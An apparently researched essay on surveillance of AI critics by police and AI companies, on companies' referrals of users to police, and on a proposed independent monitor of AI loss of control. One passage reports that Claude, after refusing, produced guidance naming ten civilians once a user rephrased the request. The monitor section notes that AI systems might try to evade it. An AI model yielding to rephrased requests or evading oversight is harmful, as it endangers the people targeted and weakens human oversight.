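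The analysts also saw "potential for significant pushback" against the planned data centers. According to the Inquirer, they said this could take the form of vandalism, protests or "more disruptive First Amendment activity". The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, assembly and petition. Sledge and Biddle report in The Intercept that the analysts listed such activity as an "indicator" of risk from domestic violent extremists. The Inquirer's version is a forecast of how opponents might behave, and is already awkward because it lists protest alongside vandalism. The Intercept's version is worse, because an officer who receives a list of indicators will look for the things on it.

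Sergeant Eric Gripp, the police spokesman, said that such assessments provide awareness and aren't meant "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". The bulletin may well comply with that rule, since it doesn't say that protest is a crime. But an analyst can follow the rule and still treat speech as a sign that a crime is coming, which is how protesters end up in the file. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, called the report an effort to "demonize community opposition" to data centers.

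The Intercept's headline overstates the case. The police did not admit anything; reporters obtained a confidential document. In it, analysts cited posts by users they did not identify, which does not show that police tracked particular critics over time. Gripp would not say whether the department still watches discussion of data centers, so later tracking is possible.

Critics have reason to worry about an extremist label even when they aren't named. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2023), a civil rights organisation, wrote to DHS about the label's use in Georgia, where activists opposed a police training center. Between December 2022 and May 2023, state authorities obtained at least 17 arrest warrants on sworn statements that DHS had classified the group Defend the Atlanta Forest as domestic violent extremists. DHS had never done so. Analysts had used the phrase loosely, and the sworn statements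 presented it as an official finding. The people named in the warrants included a legal observer and three operators of a nonprofit bail fund.

### Violence against people in the AI industry, and whom to watch for it

Two attacks in the spring of 2026 made the Philadelphia analysts look less alarmist. In April, according to the Miami Herald, a 20-year-old man attacked Sam Altman's house in San Francisco with a Molotov cocktail, then threatened to burn down the headquarters of OpenAI, which Altman runs. Nobody was hurt. The man was carrying a manifesto that listed other AI executives. Days earlier, somebody had fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported plans for a data center, and left a note that read "No data centers".

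The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation, had earlier surveyed online comments about new data centers and found threats of physical sabotage. People who study extremism remain concerned, as in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026). Data centers also face threats unrelated to local opposition. In March 2026 drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Middle East, and Iran warned that other US technology companies could be next, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

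So the police had a real danger to watch for, but the April attacks don't show that the Philadelphia analysts were watching for it in the right way. The attacks happened in California and Indiana, against a chief executive and a local politician, and neither gives any reason to think that someone who complains about water use is moving toward arson.

Opposition to AI is also statistically a poor clue to who is dangerous. Gizmodo reports that seven in ten Americans don't want a data center in their community. Suppose that 200 of the roughly 260 million adults in the country are prepared to attack a data center or a person who works on AI. The 200 is invented, but any plausible number leads to the same conclusion. If all 200 oppose data centers, an analyst who watches every opponent is watching 182 million people, of whom one in 910,000 is dangerous. Among all adults, the figure is one in 1.3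 million. A person who opposes data centers is therefore only 1.4 times as likely to be dangerous as the average adult.

Discussion of attack methods is a far better clue. Suppose that 40 of the 200 ask about methods online, and that one in 100,000 other adults does so out of curiosity or bravado, or to research a thriller. The analyst now has 2,640 people to check, of whom 40, or one in 66, are dangerous. The large majority are still harmless, so a flag should lead only to a closer look, but a small team could check that many people.

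| What the analyst watches | People watched | Dangerous people among them | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 260 million | 200 | 1 in 1,300,000 |
| Opponents of data centers | 182 million | 200 | 1 in 910,000 |
| People who discuss attack methods | 2,640 | 40 | 1 in 66 |

The narrow watch misses 160 of the 200 attackers, and some attackers will say nothing useful before they act. This is the best argument for monitoring more people, but doing so would add 182 million people and no way to pick out the 160. Better clues to the 160 would also come from conduct, such as a threat against a named person, a visit to photograph a site's fences or a record of earlier violence.

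By this standard, police had good grounds to follow LaSota's group, the Discord server and the image-board thread. Focusing on groups with proven links to violence is still hard, because a group's edges are vague. Many people who have never threatened anybody share some concern about AI with somebody who has. The focus stays narrow only if police watch people who are themselves linked to violence by more than a shared belief or forum. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, similarly said that intelligence analysts have long treated protest, and sometimes just firmly held views, as an early sign of violence.

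### Memorandum 7

Some reporters trace the police interest in AI's critics to National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). President Donald Trump signed it on 25 September, two weeks after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed. The memorandum does not mention AI, data centers or technology companies.

In the first section of the memorandum, Trump attributes recent political violence to organised campaigns and lists the "common threads" behind it, including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" and extremism on migration, race and gender. The memorandum doesn't make these views illegal, and most people who hold them have broken no law.

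The second section contains the orders, most of which depend on a crime. The Joint Terrorism Task Forces, teams led by the FBI that include local police, must investigate potential federal crimes that involve recruiting or radicalising people for political violence. They must also investigate those who fund or work for organisations that aid the offenders. The Treasury must trace the money and advise banks on reporting suspicious transactions, and the tax service must ensure that no tax-exempt group finances political violence. Trump also ordered agencies to carry out the orders "consistent with applicable law".

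A clause on guidance weakens the memorandum as a limit on monitoring. It requires the attorney general to tell investigators which "recurrent motivations" and other signs are common to violent groups, so that investigators can prevent attacks. An investigator who needs a potential crime to open a case can then search for one by motive, and the memorandum's first section already lists motives. The same clause includes trespass and civil disorder among the "politically motivated terrorist acts" that deserve priority. Protesters who sit down on a data center's building site would be trespassing, and they could fit that description if an official judged their motive political.

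So far, NSPM-7 has mainly affected the left-wing protesters it describes. Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show* reports that the FBI drew staff for the effort from across federal law enforcement, including agents and analysts from the tax service. Local police have joined in. The Intercept's *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) describes officers who accused a legal assistance group, also once targeted by Senator Joseph McCarthy, of belonging to a vast antifa conspiracy. Melinda Haas, in an essay republished under Techdirt's *domestic terrorism* heading, called the memorandum "the legal engine" behind a wave of terrorism prosecutions.

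The connection to AI's critics is much less certain. The Miami Herald's writer claimed the timing of the "anti-tech" reports was no accident but cited no document. The Philadelphia bulletin came ten weeks after the memorandum, and its analysts singled out a blog as anti-capitalist. They could have done so without an order from Washington, since fusion centers had been writing about protest movements for years. The memorandum probably made such reports easier to justify, but no public document shows that it caused them.

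### Critics as foreign agents

Another clause of the memorandum that bears on AI's opponents directs the task forces to investigate organisations, and Americans with close foreign ties, that support domestic terrorism while breaking the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). That law, which Congress passed in 1938 to expose Nazi agents, requires people who do political work for a foreign power to register publicly.

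In June 2026 Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Justice Department asking it to investigate foreign influence on opposition to American data centers. Klippenstein (2026) reproduces the letter in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*. Cotton's main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. Cotton claimed that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network of nonprofits, and complained that nobody in the network had been charged under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). A few days earlier, Republican leaders of a House committee had asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on the same subject.

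The public has good reason to want to know when a foreign government secretly pays for a campaign, and the law can serve that purpose. In May 2026 a jury convicted former congressman David Rivera over a secret lobbying campaign, according to *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, a briefing by the law firm Holtzman Vogel. But the evidence of foreign influence on data center opposition is easy to exaggerate. In *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), Axios reported on a letter citing an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion in data center projects in Virginia alone. That estimate can't show how much of the opposition came from abroad. Axios also noted that officials of both parties increasingly support moratoriums on data centers, which suggests that the opposition has plenty of domestic support.

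In September the argument widened from particular organisations to the public. Trump wrote on 14 September that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China. Two days later, according to Klippenstein, the Justice Department warned "citizens and noncitizens" that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in "any public activity", including "public demonstrations", must notify the government or risk prosecution.

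The phrases that Klippenstein quotes describe what a person's activity helps to achieve. FARA instead covers people who act "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign power, as Reason's *Free Speech* (2026) explains. A retired teacher in Virginia and an official in Beijing may both want to stop the data center next door to her. Under FARA, their shared goal doesn't matter unless the official asked or directed her to act. A test based on shared goals would make her a suspect because of her opinion. Reason adds that the Justice Department tried to prosecute the civil rights activist W.E.B. Du Bois under the law in 1951.

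Klippenstein presents the warning as an attack on critics of AI. The president's posts make that a reasonable guess, but the warning names no protest, movement or subject. In February 2025, the department's leadership had limited criminal investigations under FARA to matters resembling espionage, which would exclude an ordinary protester. The September warning makes it unclear whether that limit still applies.

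AI companies have an interest in how the government sees their critics. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reported that industry groups had spent months lobbying for AI companies and federal police to share more information about US citizens, partly by proposing to class AI as critical infrastructure. If the groups succeed, the security files the companies already keep will matter more.

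### Company protective intelligence

AI companies have a duty to protect their staff, and the attack on Altman's home showed that the danger is real. The protective intelligence documents that have become public concern Anthropic, but OpenAI has at least as strong a reason to run a similar team.

Anthropic's *Protective Intelligence Specialist* is a job advertisement for someone to monitor open sources, social media and the dark web for threats to the company's executives and staff. The specialist will also lead investigations of "persons of interest" to judge how credible and severe a threat is, and will build relationships with police and intelligence agencies. Anthropic asks for experience with WAVR-21, a structured method for assessing the risk of workplace violence. The job is mostly about people who may hurt somebody. The advertisement's one loose phrase is in its description of the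 wider security team, which manages physical risks in a way that protects Anthropic's "people, assets, operations, and reputation". The phrase is loose because a critic can harm the company's reputation without threatening anybody.

Boguslaw found a second advertisement that goes further. Anthropic wanted a specialist in enterprise intelligence who would look into dangers to the company around the world, and it counted "activism" among them, alongside crime, terrorism and political upheaval. The specialist's duties include deep research and collecting open-source information on "specific threats, actors, and events". Listing activism as a threat extends the company's mandate from threats to viewpoints, because activism is mostly lawful and research on an "actor" means research on a person or a group.

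Anthropic's use of information about protests looks more modest in the one case its staff have described. In a 2025 podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages the company's security operations center, recalled an executive's visit to a large city. Samdesk, a company that sells Anthropic alerts about risks, warned the team that a planned protest would start early. The team had about an hour to choose another route and bring the executive into the hotel through a service entrance. For this, it needed to know only the protest's time and place. In the account that Boguslaw quotes, Ellison did not say that the protest was related to AI or that the team looked into the people who took part.

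The person-of-interest process is more intrusive because it attaches information to individuals and keeps it. In July 2026 Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" in order to "catch escalation patterns early". The Journal reported that several people involved in incidents that Anthropic had taken to the police were already in the process. This is some evidence that the process finds the right people, but it is hard to weigh because Anthropic did not say how many people it tracks. Four later offenders on a list of ten would be much stronger evidence than four on a list of 5,000. People on the list may also be more likely to be reported to the police because staff are already watching them.

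The effect on critics depends on what puts a person on the list. Repeated messages that name an executive and mention a weapon are a sound reason to list someone. A history of angry posts about the company is a bad reason, but a tired analyst could describe both as escalating behaviour. It also matters whether information can pass between the teams. Anthropic has reported a man to the police for what he typed to Claude, so its security staff can in some cases draw on what people type to Claude, a source that no ordinary company has.

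Boguslaw concludes that Anthropic is building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. Krištopaitytė (2026) makes the same claim in the headline *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. The published evidence consists of a job advertisement that lists "activism" among threats, a protest alert, and a process for tracking people whose behaviour worries the company. These could become such a system, but they don't establish that Anthropic has built one or that it tracks anyone for opposing AI. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment, and the company's statement to the Journal addresses the tracking of behaviour but doesn't explain what it means by activism.

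Anthropic staff disclosed most of this themselves, in advertisements and on a podcast. They were more open than the fusion centers, but the disclosures came from recruitment and publicity, and they give outsiders no way to inspect the list. A narrower job description would be an easy improvement. If the company had asked for somebody to track "protests near our staff and offices", the team could still have steered its executive around the protest. Asking for somebody to investigate activism allows the new specialist to research people who have no intention of going near the company's staff or offices.

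## The rules AI companies and independent monitors have published

Anthropic's job advertisements describe whom its security staff may look at. Usage policies, privacy policies, threat reports and, in OpenAI's case, a letter to a government minister cover what a company may do with the information. Most of these documents leave the important decisions to the company's own staff. Several were tested in practice in 2026, so readers can judge some of them by more than their wording.

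### What the threat reports disclose

Since early 2024, OpenAI has published accounts of the misuse it stops. A case in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) is probably the best argument for monitoring of this kind. Investigators found a group of ChatGPT accounts, which they named "Peer Review", whose operators were writing sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool read posts on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, picked out calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and sent the results to the Chinese authorities. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents who were monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

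OpenAI thought the operators were in China because they wrote in Chinese, kept mainland business hours and seemed to type their requests by hand. They also asked ChatGPT to translate screenshots, some of which announced protests for Uyghur rights in Western cities. OpenAI said it could not establish whether the pitches were true or whether anyone had ever run the tool. The code mostly used a version of Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download, so banning the accounts took away the operators' programming help but could not switch off the tool.

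OpenAI could expose a tool for watching protesters only because its staff read what the users behind it had typed. The tool worked much like a threat team. The two differ in their purpose, in who receives the information and in what the recipients then do to people, so written limits on those three things matter more than limits on technique.

OpenAI found a similar case a year later. A Chinese law enforcement official had used ChatGPT to keep a diary of a campaign against dissidents abroad, according to The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026). The campaign involved impersonating US immigration officials and forging court documents. OpenAI's investigators matched the entries to real incidents.

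Anthropic's September 2026 report has a chapter of about 30 pages on surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* recounts how a single consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system that drew data from the country's mobile operators and compiled dossiers on people. An office in China that gathers intelligence on religious affairs replaced many teams of analysts with one team and an AI assistant, and produced thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the Malian government then ran its platform locally with other models.

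Anthropic's usage policy forbids surveillance and profiling without consent. Claude refused several requests from one operation for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas in bulk, according to the anoni.net community's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). In another case, Claude refused to write a surveillance report, but after the user rephrased the request it produced guidance that named ten civilians. The operators lost their accounts under this policy, but it did not protect everyone they targeted.

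The reports are a much weaker check on the companies themselves. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable, so readers can't count the harmless accounts its investigators looked at. Some attributions are also uncertain. In one surveillance case, Anthropic had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for a state security agency. The reports are untested as public logs, because there is no record of a government or customer pressing either company to leave a case out.

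OpenAI is more specific about its partners than Anthropic, which shares intelligence "where appropriate". OpenAI passes findings to hosting companies, social media platforms and outside researchers, and it acts on tips in return. On a lead from Meta, it banned a group of accounts that may have belonged to a scam operation in Cambodia. A person can therefore lose an account at one company because of a judgment made at another. In one case OpenAI described, it found web addresses from which suspected North Korean hackers distributed malicious files. It removed identifying details before submitting the addresses to a public scanning service, so defenders could use them without learning about the account. There is no record of a partner pressing either company to share more, so both companies' sharing practices are untested.

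### What Citizen Lab's researchers asked for

The published rules do very little for the dissidents in these cases, who were not customers. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance, asked AI companies to change that by treating transnational repression separately from domestic surveillance and influence operations, and by acting in three areas. Transnational repression means a government's efforts to intimidate and silence critics who live abroad.

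Pundyk and colleagues want companies to notify the people under threat. Google and Apple already warn their own users when state-backed attackers target them. An AI company has a harder task, because a government may use Claude to profile an exile who has never used it, and Anthropic may have no way to reach her. Pundyk and colleagues therefore recommend notices to whole communities, in languages and formats their members can understand.

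On detection, they advise companies to look for a combination of social media monitoring, geolocation, profiling of people's weaknesses and guesses about their politics, rather than rely on obviously repressive words. This would probably be better at catching professional operations, which have no need to describe their work as repression. But a journalist tracing a militia's members also searches social media and works out where photographs were taken, so a person would need to review these flags carefully.

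The third request is for companies to preserve evidence, since some digital campaigns against exiles have ended in physical harm, and victims and prosecutors have gone to court. According to the Chinese edition of the anoni.net article *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), Pundyk and colleagues want companies to keep detailed incident records, including the data that links an operation to its operators. They accept that what a company should keep depends on local law and remains in dispute.

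The request to preserve evidence conflicts with retention limits. A company that keeps the logs of an operation against exiles also keeps the exiles' names, contacts and whereabouts. It could reduce the danger to them by sealing the logs, barring its other teams from access and setting a deletion date that only a court can extend.

By 8 November anoni.net had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI. The three requests are still untested proposals.

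### When a company calls the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, DW reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. Its automated tools and human investigators had identified the account while looking for users who planned violence, according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed her activity, and some wanted to contact the police, as the law firm Edelson, a critic of OpenAI, recounts in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. The company's leaders decided against it because they thought the account did not meet their policy's requirement of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to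 others".

Sixteen days after the shooting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the new rule in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible", O'Leary (2026) wrote, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing its target, means and timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that this work had started several months before the letter, so the change seems to have begun before the shooting. But after Canadian ministers called the company in, OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically and get better at detecting banned users who return. The attacker had opened a second account,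 which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

O'Leary didn't mention a drawback of the last promise. To recognise a banned user who comes back, OpenAI has to keep some record of everyone it has banned, including people it banned by mistake.

OpenAI's old threshold failed as a limit on what reaches the police. It stopped a referral that some staff wanted, and within months OpenAI had replaced it with a looser one. After eight deaths, many people will think OpenAI was right to replace it. No case has yet shown whether the new criteria would stop a referral that a government wanted.

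Anthropic's best-known referral concerned its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the San Francisco Standard, as retold by Boguslaw, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police but refused to show them the messages, citing internal policy. The man told the newspaper he had been joking. The referral probably dates from 2026, because Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, puts it within six weeks of another referral, though Common Dreams places it a year earlier.

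Boguslaw objects that Anthropic reported a man for speech and then withheld the evidence. Withholding it is partly defensible, because police should normally have to persuade a judge before seeing someone's private conversations, and Anthropic has reportedly promised to require a warrant or subpoena except in emergencies. But the officers had to judge the threat from the company's description, and nobody outside Anthropic could check whether his words read like a plan or a bad joke.

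US law makes the choice look odder still. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that a provider may hand over messages in an emergency if it reasonably believes that somebody is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic could therefore have shared the messages if it believed Amodei was in such danger. Otherwise, its reason for going to the police was weaker, though a company may still report a threat against its staff as any victim would.

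The withholding rule kept a conversation out of a police file, but the user still ended up in one. The pattern may extend beyond this case. Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five concerned threats made in Claude chats, and in those Anthropic gave the police identifying information even when its own security staff doubted the threat. The Focal is a small local outlet, but it was working from records, so its account should be sound if it read them correctly.

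Anthropic also reports threats against others. In October 2026, Florida deputies arrested a woman after the company passed on a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, 2026). Human reviewers had flagged the conversation, in which she later mentioned getting a new gun (Slashdot, *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement*, 2026). Users can't tell how much less would have led Anthropic to report her.

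Brinsa complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for referrals. The nearest thing is a clause in its privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post that the forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against AI-written text, summarises it. Anthropic may share personal data, including conversations, when it believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary for any of four purposes:

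- to comply with the law or an enforceable government request
- to prevent serious harm to a person or property
- to deal with fraud or other illegal activity
- to enforce its terms and protect the rights, property and safety of itself, its users and others

These purposes don't specify how strong a reviewer's evidence must be. The critic worries most about "illegal activity", a category that expands whenever a government criminalizes a form of protest. There is no record of a government using the clause this way, but it would do little to stop one that tried.

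### The pressure to report more

Almost all the pressure on the companies is to report more. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient", and families have sued. A company that stays silent before an attack may face lawsuits, criticism from ministers and a ruined reputation, whereas a harmless user it reports may never learn where the police got the tip. Even a careful company would therefore be tempted to report too much.

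A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to suspend users whose activity threatens the integrity of a model, and to report to DHS within 15 days of doing so. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) describes fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations. Testing a model's defences without permission might be treated as a threat to its integrity, so an account suspension that now ends with a form email could lead to a file at DHS. The bill came after AI agents had hacked outside systems, and its sponsors did not present it as a way to track users.

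OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. The strength of this objection to reporting more depends on how many more harmless people a looser rule refers for each additional attacker it finds. Suppose reviewers read 30,020 accounts with violent content, and 20 belong to people who will attack somebody. Under a strict rule, they refer 10 of the 20, along with 1% of the harmless users, or 300 people. Under a looser rule, they refer 15 of the 20 and 5% of the harmless users, or 1,500 people. The looser rule finds five more attackers but refers 1,200 more harmless people, or 240 for each additional attacker.

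These numbers are invented, but the tradeoff is real, and 240 police visits may not be too many to prevent a school shooting. That depends on what happens during a visit. A trained officer who knocks on the door and leaves no record does little harm, but an armed response can kill a suicidal teenager. In a country that prosecutes dissent, the company's report may send someone to prison for their political views. A single global threshold ignores these differences, which is a reason to take seriously OpenAI's promise to adapt its criteria to Canada.

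A legal duty to report could also backfire. US law allows companies to report dangerous users but generally doesn't require them to. The main exception is child sexual abuse material, which providers must report if they find it. Courts have accepted that duty partly because providers don't have to search for the material. De Mello Barreto points out that a similar rule for AI might persuade some companies to stop looking, or to move to encrypted systems and models that run on the user's own device.

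His alternative borrows from banking law, which makes banks keep certain records but requires legal process before the government can see them. For AI, he suggests scanning only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons. The law could ban bulk transfer of unflagged conversations and bar police from using the data for anything else. It could also require deletion after a fixed period unless a warrant preserves the data, and let users sue over improper access. Such a law would be much stricter than the companies' own rules, but no legislature has passed it, so it is untested.

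| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | A stricter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers human review? | An automated flag; O’Leary's letter gives no threshold | Leads from detection tools, staff, partners and open sources | Defined signs of catastrophic misuse only (de Mello Barreto) |
| What goes to the police? | Cases with a potential risk of imminent violence, even without a stated target, means or timing | Data that staff believe in good faith is reasonably necessary to share | Legal process first, as for US bank records |
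| What goes to partners? | Findings, stripped of identifying details in one published example | Intelligence "where appropriate" | No bulk transfer of unflagged conversations |
| How long does the record of a referral last? | The letter sets no period | The sharing clause sets no period | Deletion on a fixed date unless a warrant preserves it |
| Does anyone tell the person? | The letter makes no such promise | The sharing clause makes no such promise | Google warns users whom state-backed attackers target |
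| Can the person contest a referral? | The letter offers no route | The sharing clause offers no route | Microsoft had to persuade a court before it seized a website |

The gaps matter most in the last three rows. A company can reverse a mistaken ban, but it can't remove a name from a police database. General retention periods for chats don't solve this because they don't cover copies that the police or a partner holds. Google's warnings and Microsoft's lawsuit show that notice and outside review are practical in some security work. Neither covers a user whom a company refers to the police, and a warning could tip off somebody planning an attack. Notifying the user after the police have closed the matter would avoid that.

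### Contract limits and the Pentagon

A company can also restrict how customers use its products. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded full access to Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline, Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede", as TechRadar reported in *‘We cannot in good conscience accede to their request’*.

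Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that the government had previously used only for entities tied to foreign adversaries. The designation threatened to shut Anthropic out of all defence contracting, including contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California ruled that the designation was unlawful, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". According to Faegre Drinker, she found that the department had misread the statute, skipped required procedures and retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects.

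Anthropic refused a powerful customer's demand to remove its restriction on surveillance, and in August a court blocked the punishment the company faced for refusing. The dispute may not be over. The judge suspended her ruling for seven days so that the Justice Department could appeal, and in early September a separate Anthropic lawsuit over a related designation was still pending in Washington.

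The ruling protects less than it may seem to, because it concerns retaliation against one supplier and does not prohibit the Pentagon from carrying out the same surveillance with another company's model. Anthropic could also relax the terms itself, and Boguslaw notes that it has been hiring for "national security sales". A smaller firm might well have given in at the first threat, and the government has other ways to hurt a company. In a separate dispute in 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched both off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

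The restriction also binds only the customer. Anthropic can refuse to help a government watch Americans, but no outside party has a similar contract restricting Anthropic's own threat team.

### A monitor that no AI company controls

In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues, working through a programme of the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, proposed an international body, independent of the AI companies, that would build a continuous picture of what advanced AI systems are doing and warn others before a loss of control becomes irreversible. It would not regulate companies, respond to incidents or serve any country's security agencies.

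In the federated design, governments, universities, civil society groups and individual analysts would pool information under common standards. One might track AI chip purchases in company filings, while another reports odd behaviour by AI agents on developer forums. The design is modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses public information to supplement its nuclear inspections. State-backed AI safety institutes would give the monitor a route to companies' private data, which it would have no power to demand. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who led the Loss of Control Observatory study, advised the project, which may help explain why the Observatory's method is one of the project's top priorities.

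Bollinger and colleagues estimate that the body would need about $50 million for its first two to three years, mainly from philanthropic foundations. They acknowledge that foundations answer to no electorate, can lose interest quickly and, in AI safety, are concentrated in the United States and Britain. To address this, they propose a cap on the share that any funder or region may contribute, with a mechanism to enforce it. They would count company money routed through a foundation as company money. They would accept computing power and staff on loan from AI companies, but only under agreements that keep the donors out of decisions about what to study and publish. A cap is easier to check than a promise of independence because anyone who can see the accounts can calculate each funder's share.

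To guard against misuse of the monitor, the proposal would share detailed detection signatures only with restricted groups of practitioners, which would make evasion harder. The body's collected intelligence would also attract spies, commercial rivals and perhaps AI systems that regard it as a threat, so Bollinger and colleagues want its security to be as strong as that of the AI companies, with regular tests against attempts at evasion.

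Both dangers come from outsiders who want to defeat the monitor or steal from it. The governance chapter offers much less protection against the monitor's own staff, contributors or sponsors using it against people. It sets no limit on how long contributors can keep the posts they collect, does not prohibit passing them to police, and provides no appeal for a programmer whose forum account an analyst mistakes for a rogue agent. Open participation makes these omissions more serious, because hundreds of volunteers could each keep their own copies. Restricting access to the signatures also has a drawback, because outsiders couldn't check what the monitor was looking for.

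Nobody has built the body, so its funding cap, federated structure and separation from security agencies are untested. They mostly protect against capture by AI companies or a single government, so a monitor could meet all three requirements and still keep a file on the student with the pseudonym.

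## The record of content moderation bodies

Organisations that find harmful posts and get them removed have existed since the 1990s, so they have a track record, which the proposed AI monitor lacks. Governments, courts and companies have pushed many of them to expand beyond their original scope. They are a useful comparison for AI threat monitoring because they also search what other people have published, decide what is dangerous and tell somebody who can act on it. Several also relied on the safeguards that AI companies and researchers now propose.

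### A filter built for child abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that takes reports from the public about child sexual abuse images. Internet companies provide most of its funding. It keeps a list of web addresses where such images appear, and internet providers block those addresses. Few monitors have a narrower mandate, since the law defines the images and hardly anybody defends them.

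In December 2008 a member of the public reported the cover of a 1976 album by the German band the Scorpions, which showed a naked girl. Wikipedia reproduced the cover in its article on the album. The IWF judged the picture "potentially illegal" and put two Wikipedia URLs on its list, and parts of the site were blocked in Britain from Friday 5 December to the following Tuesday, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Technical aspects of the censoring of Wikipedia* (2008). Iptegrity's *UK ISPS lock out Wikipedia in filtering error* reported that the providers included Virgin Media, Sky and TalkTalk. Because of their filters, large numbers of customers appeared to Wikipedia under a handful of IP addresses. Wikipedia could no longer tell vandals from honest users, so it stopped many British readers from editing any page.

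After Wikipedia objected, the IWF invoked its appeals procedure, according to a statement reproduced in *Internet Watch Foundation U-Turns on Wikipedia Block* (MarkJ, 2008). The review confirmed that the picture might well breach the Protection of Children Act 1978. The IWF's board still took the page off the list, citing "the length of time the image has existed and its wide availability" (York, 2008, *IWF Removes Wikipedia Blacklisting in UK*).

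The legal definition did not prevent this episode, since the IWF thought the picture fell within it both before and after the reversal. The outcome changed because the board could weigh context, such as whether it made sense to block an encyclopedia over a picture that had been in record shops for decades. The appeal was quick, but the IWF heard it itself, and the complainant ran one of the most visited websites in the world. The owner of a small forum might not have noticed the block, and would probably have waited longer than four days for the board's attention.

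The IWF list kept to its subject, but the technology that used it was later extended to other material. BT's Cleanfeed system blocked addresses on the list, and in 2011 six film companies asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. A court had already ruled against the site's predecessor, which disappeared and came back offshore under a new name. The film companies relied on section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which lets a court order a provider to act if the provider knows that people are using its service to infringe copyright.

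BT argued that European law forbids a general duty on providers to monitor their customers, and that the order would breach the right to free expression because it was not "prescribed by law". According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge, Mr Justice Arnold, rejected both arguments, holding that blocking one site required no general monitoring and that anyone reading the statute could have foreseen such an order. BT's publicity also counted against it, because the company had proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems and "could not now deny it", according to a summary of *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*. *Court Gives UK ISP BT 14 Days* (MarkJ, 2011) reports that the final order gave BT 14 days to start blocking at its own expense, and covered any other address the site's operators might use.

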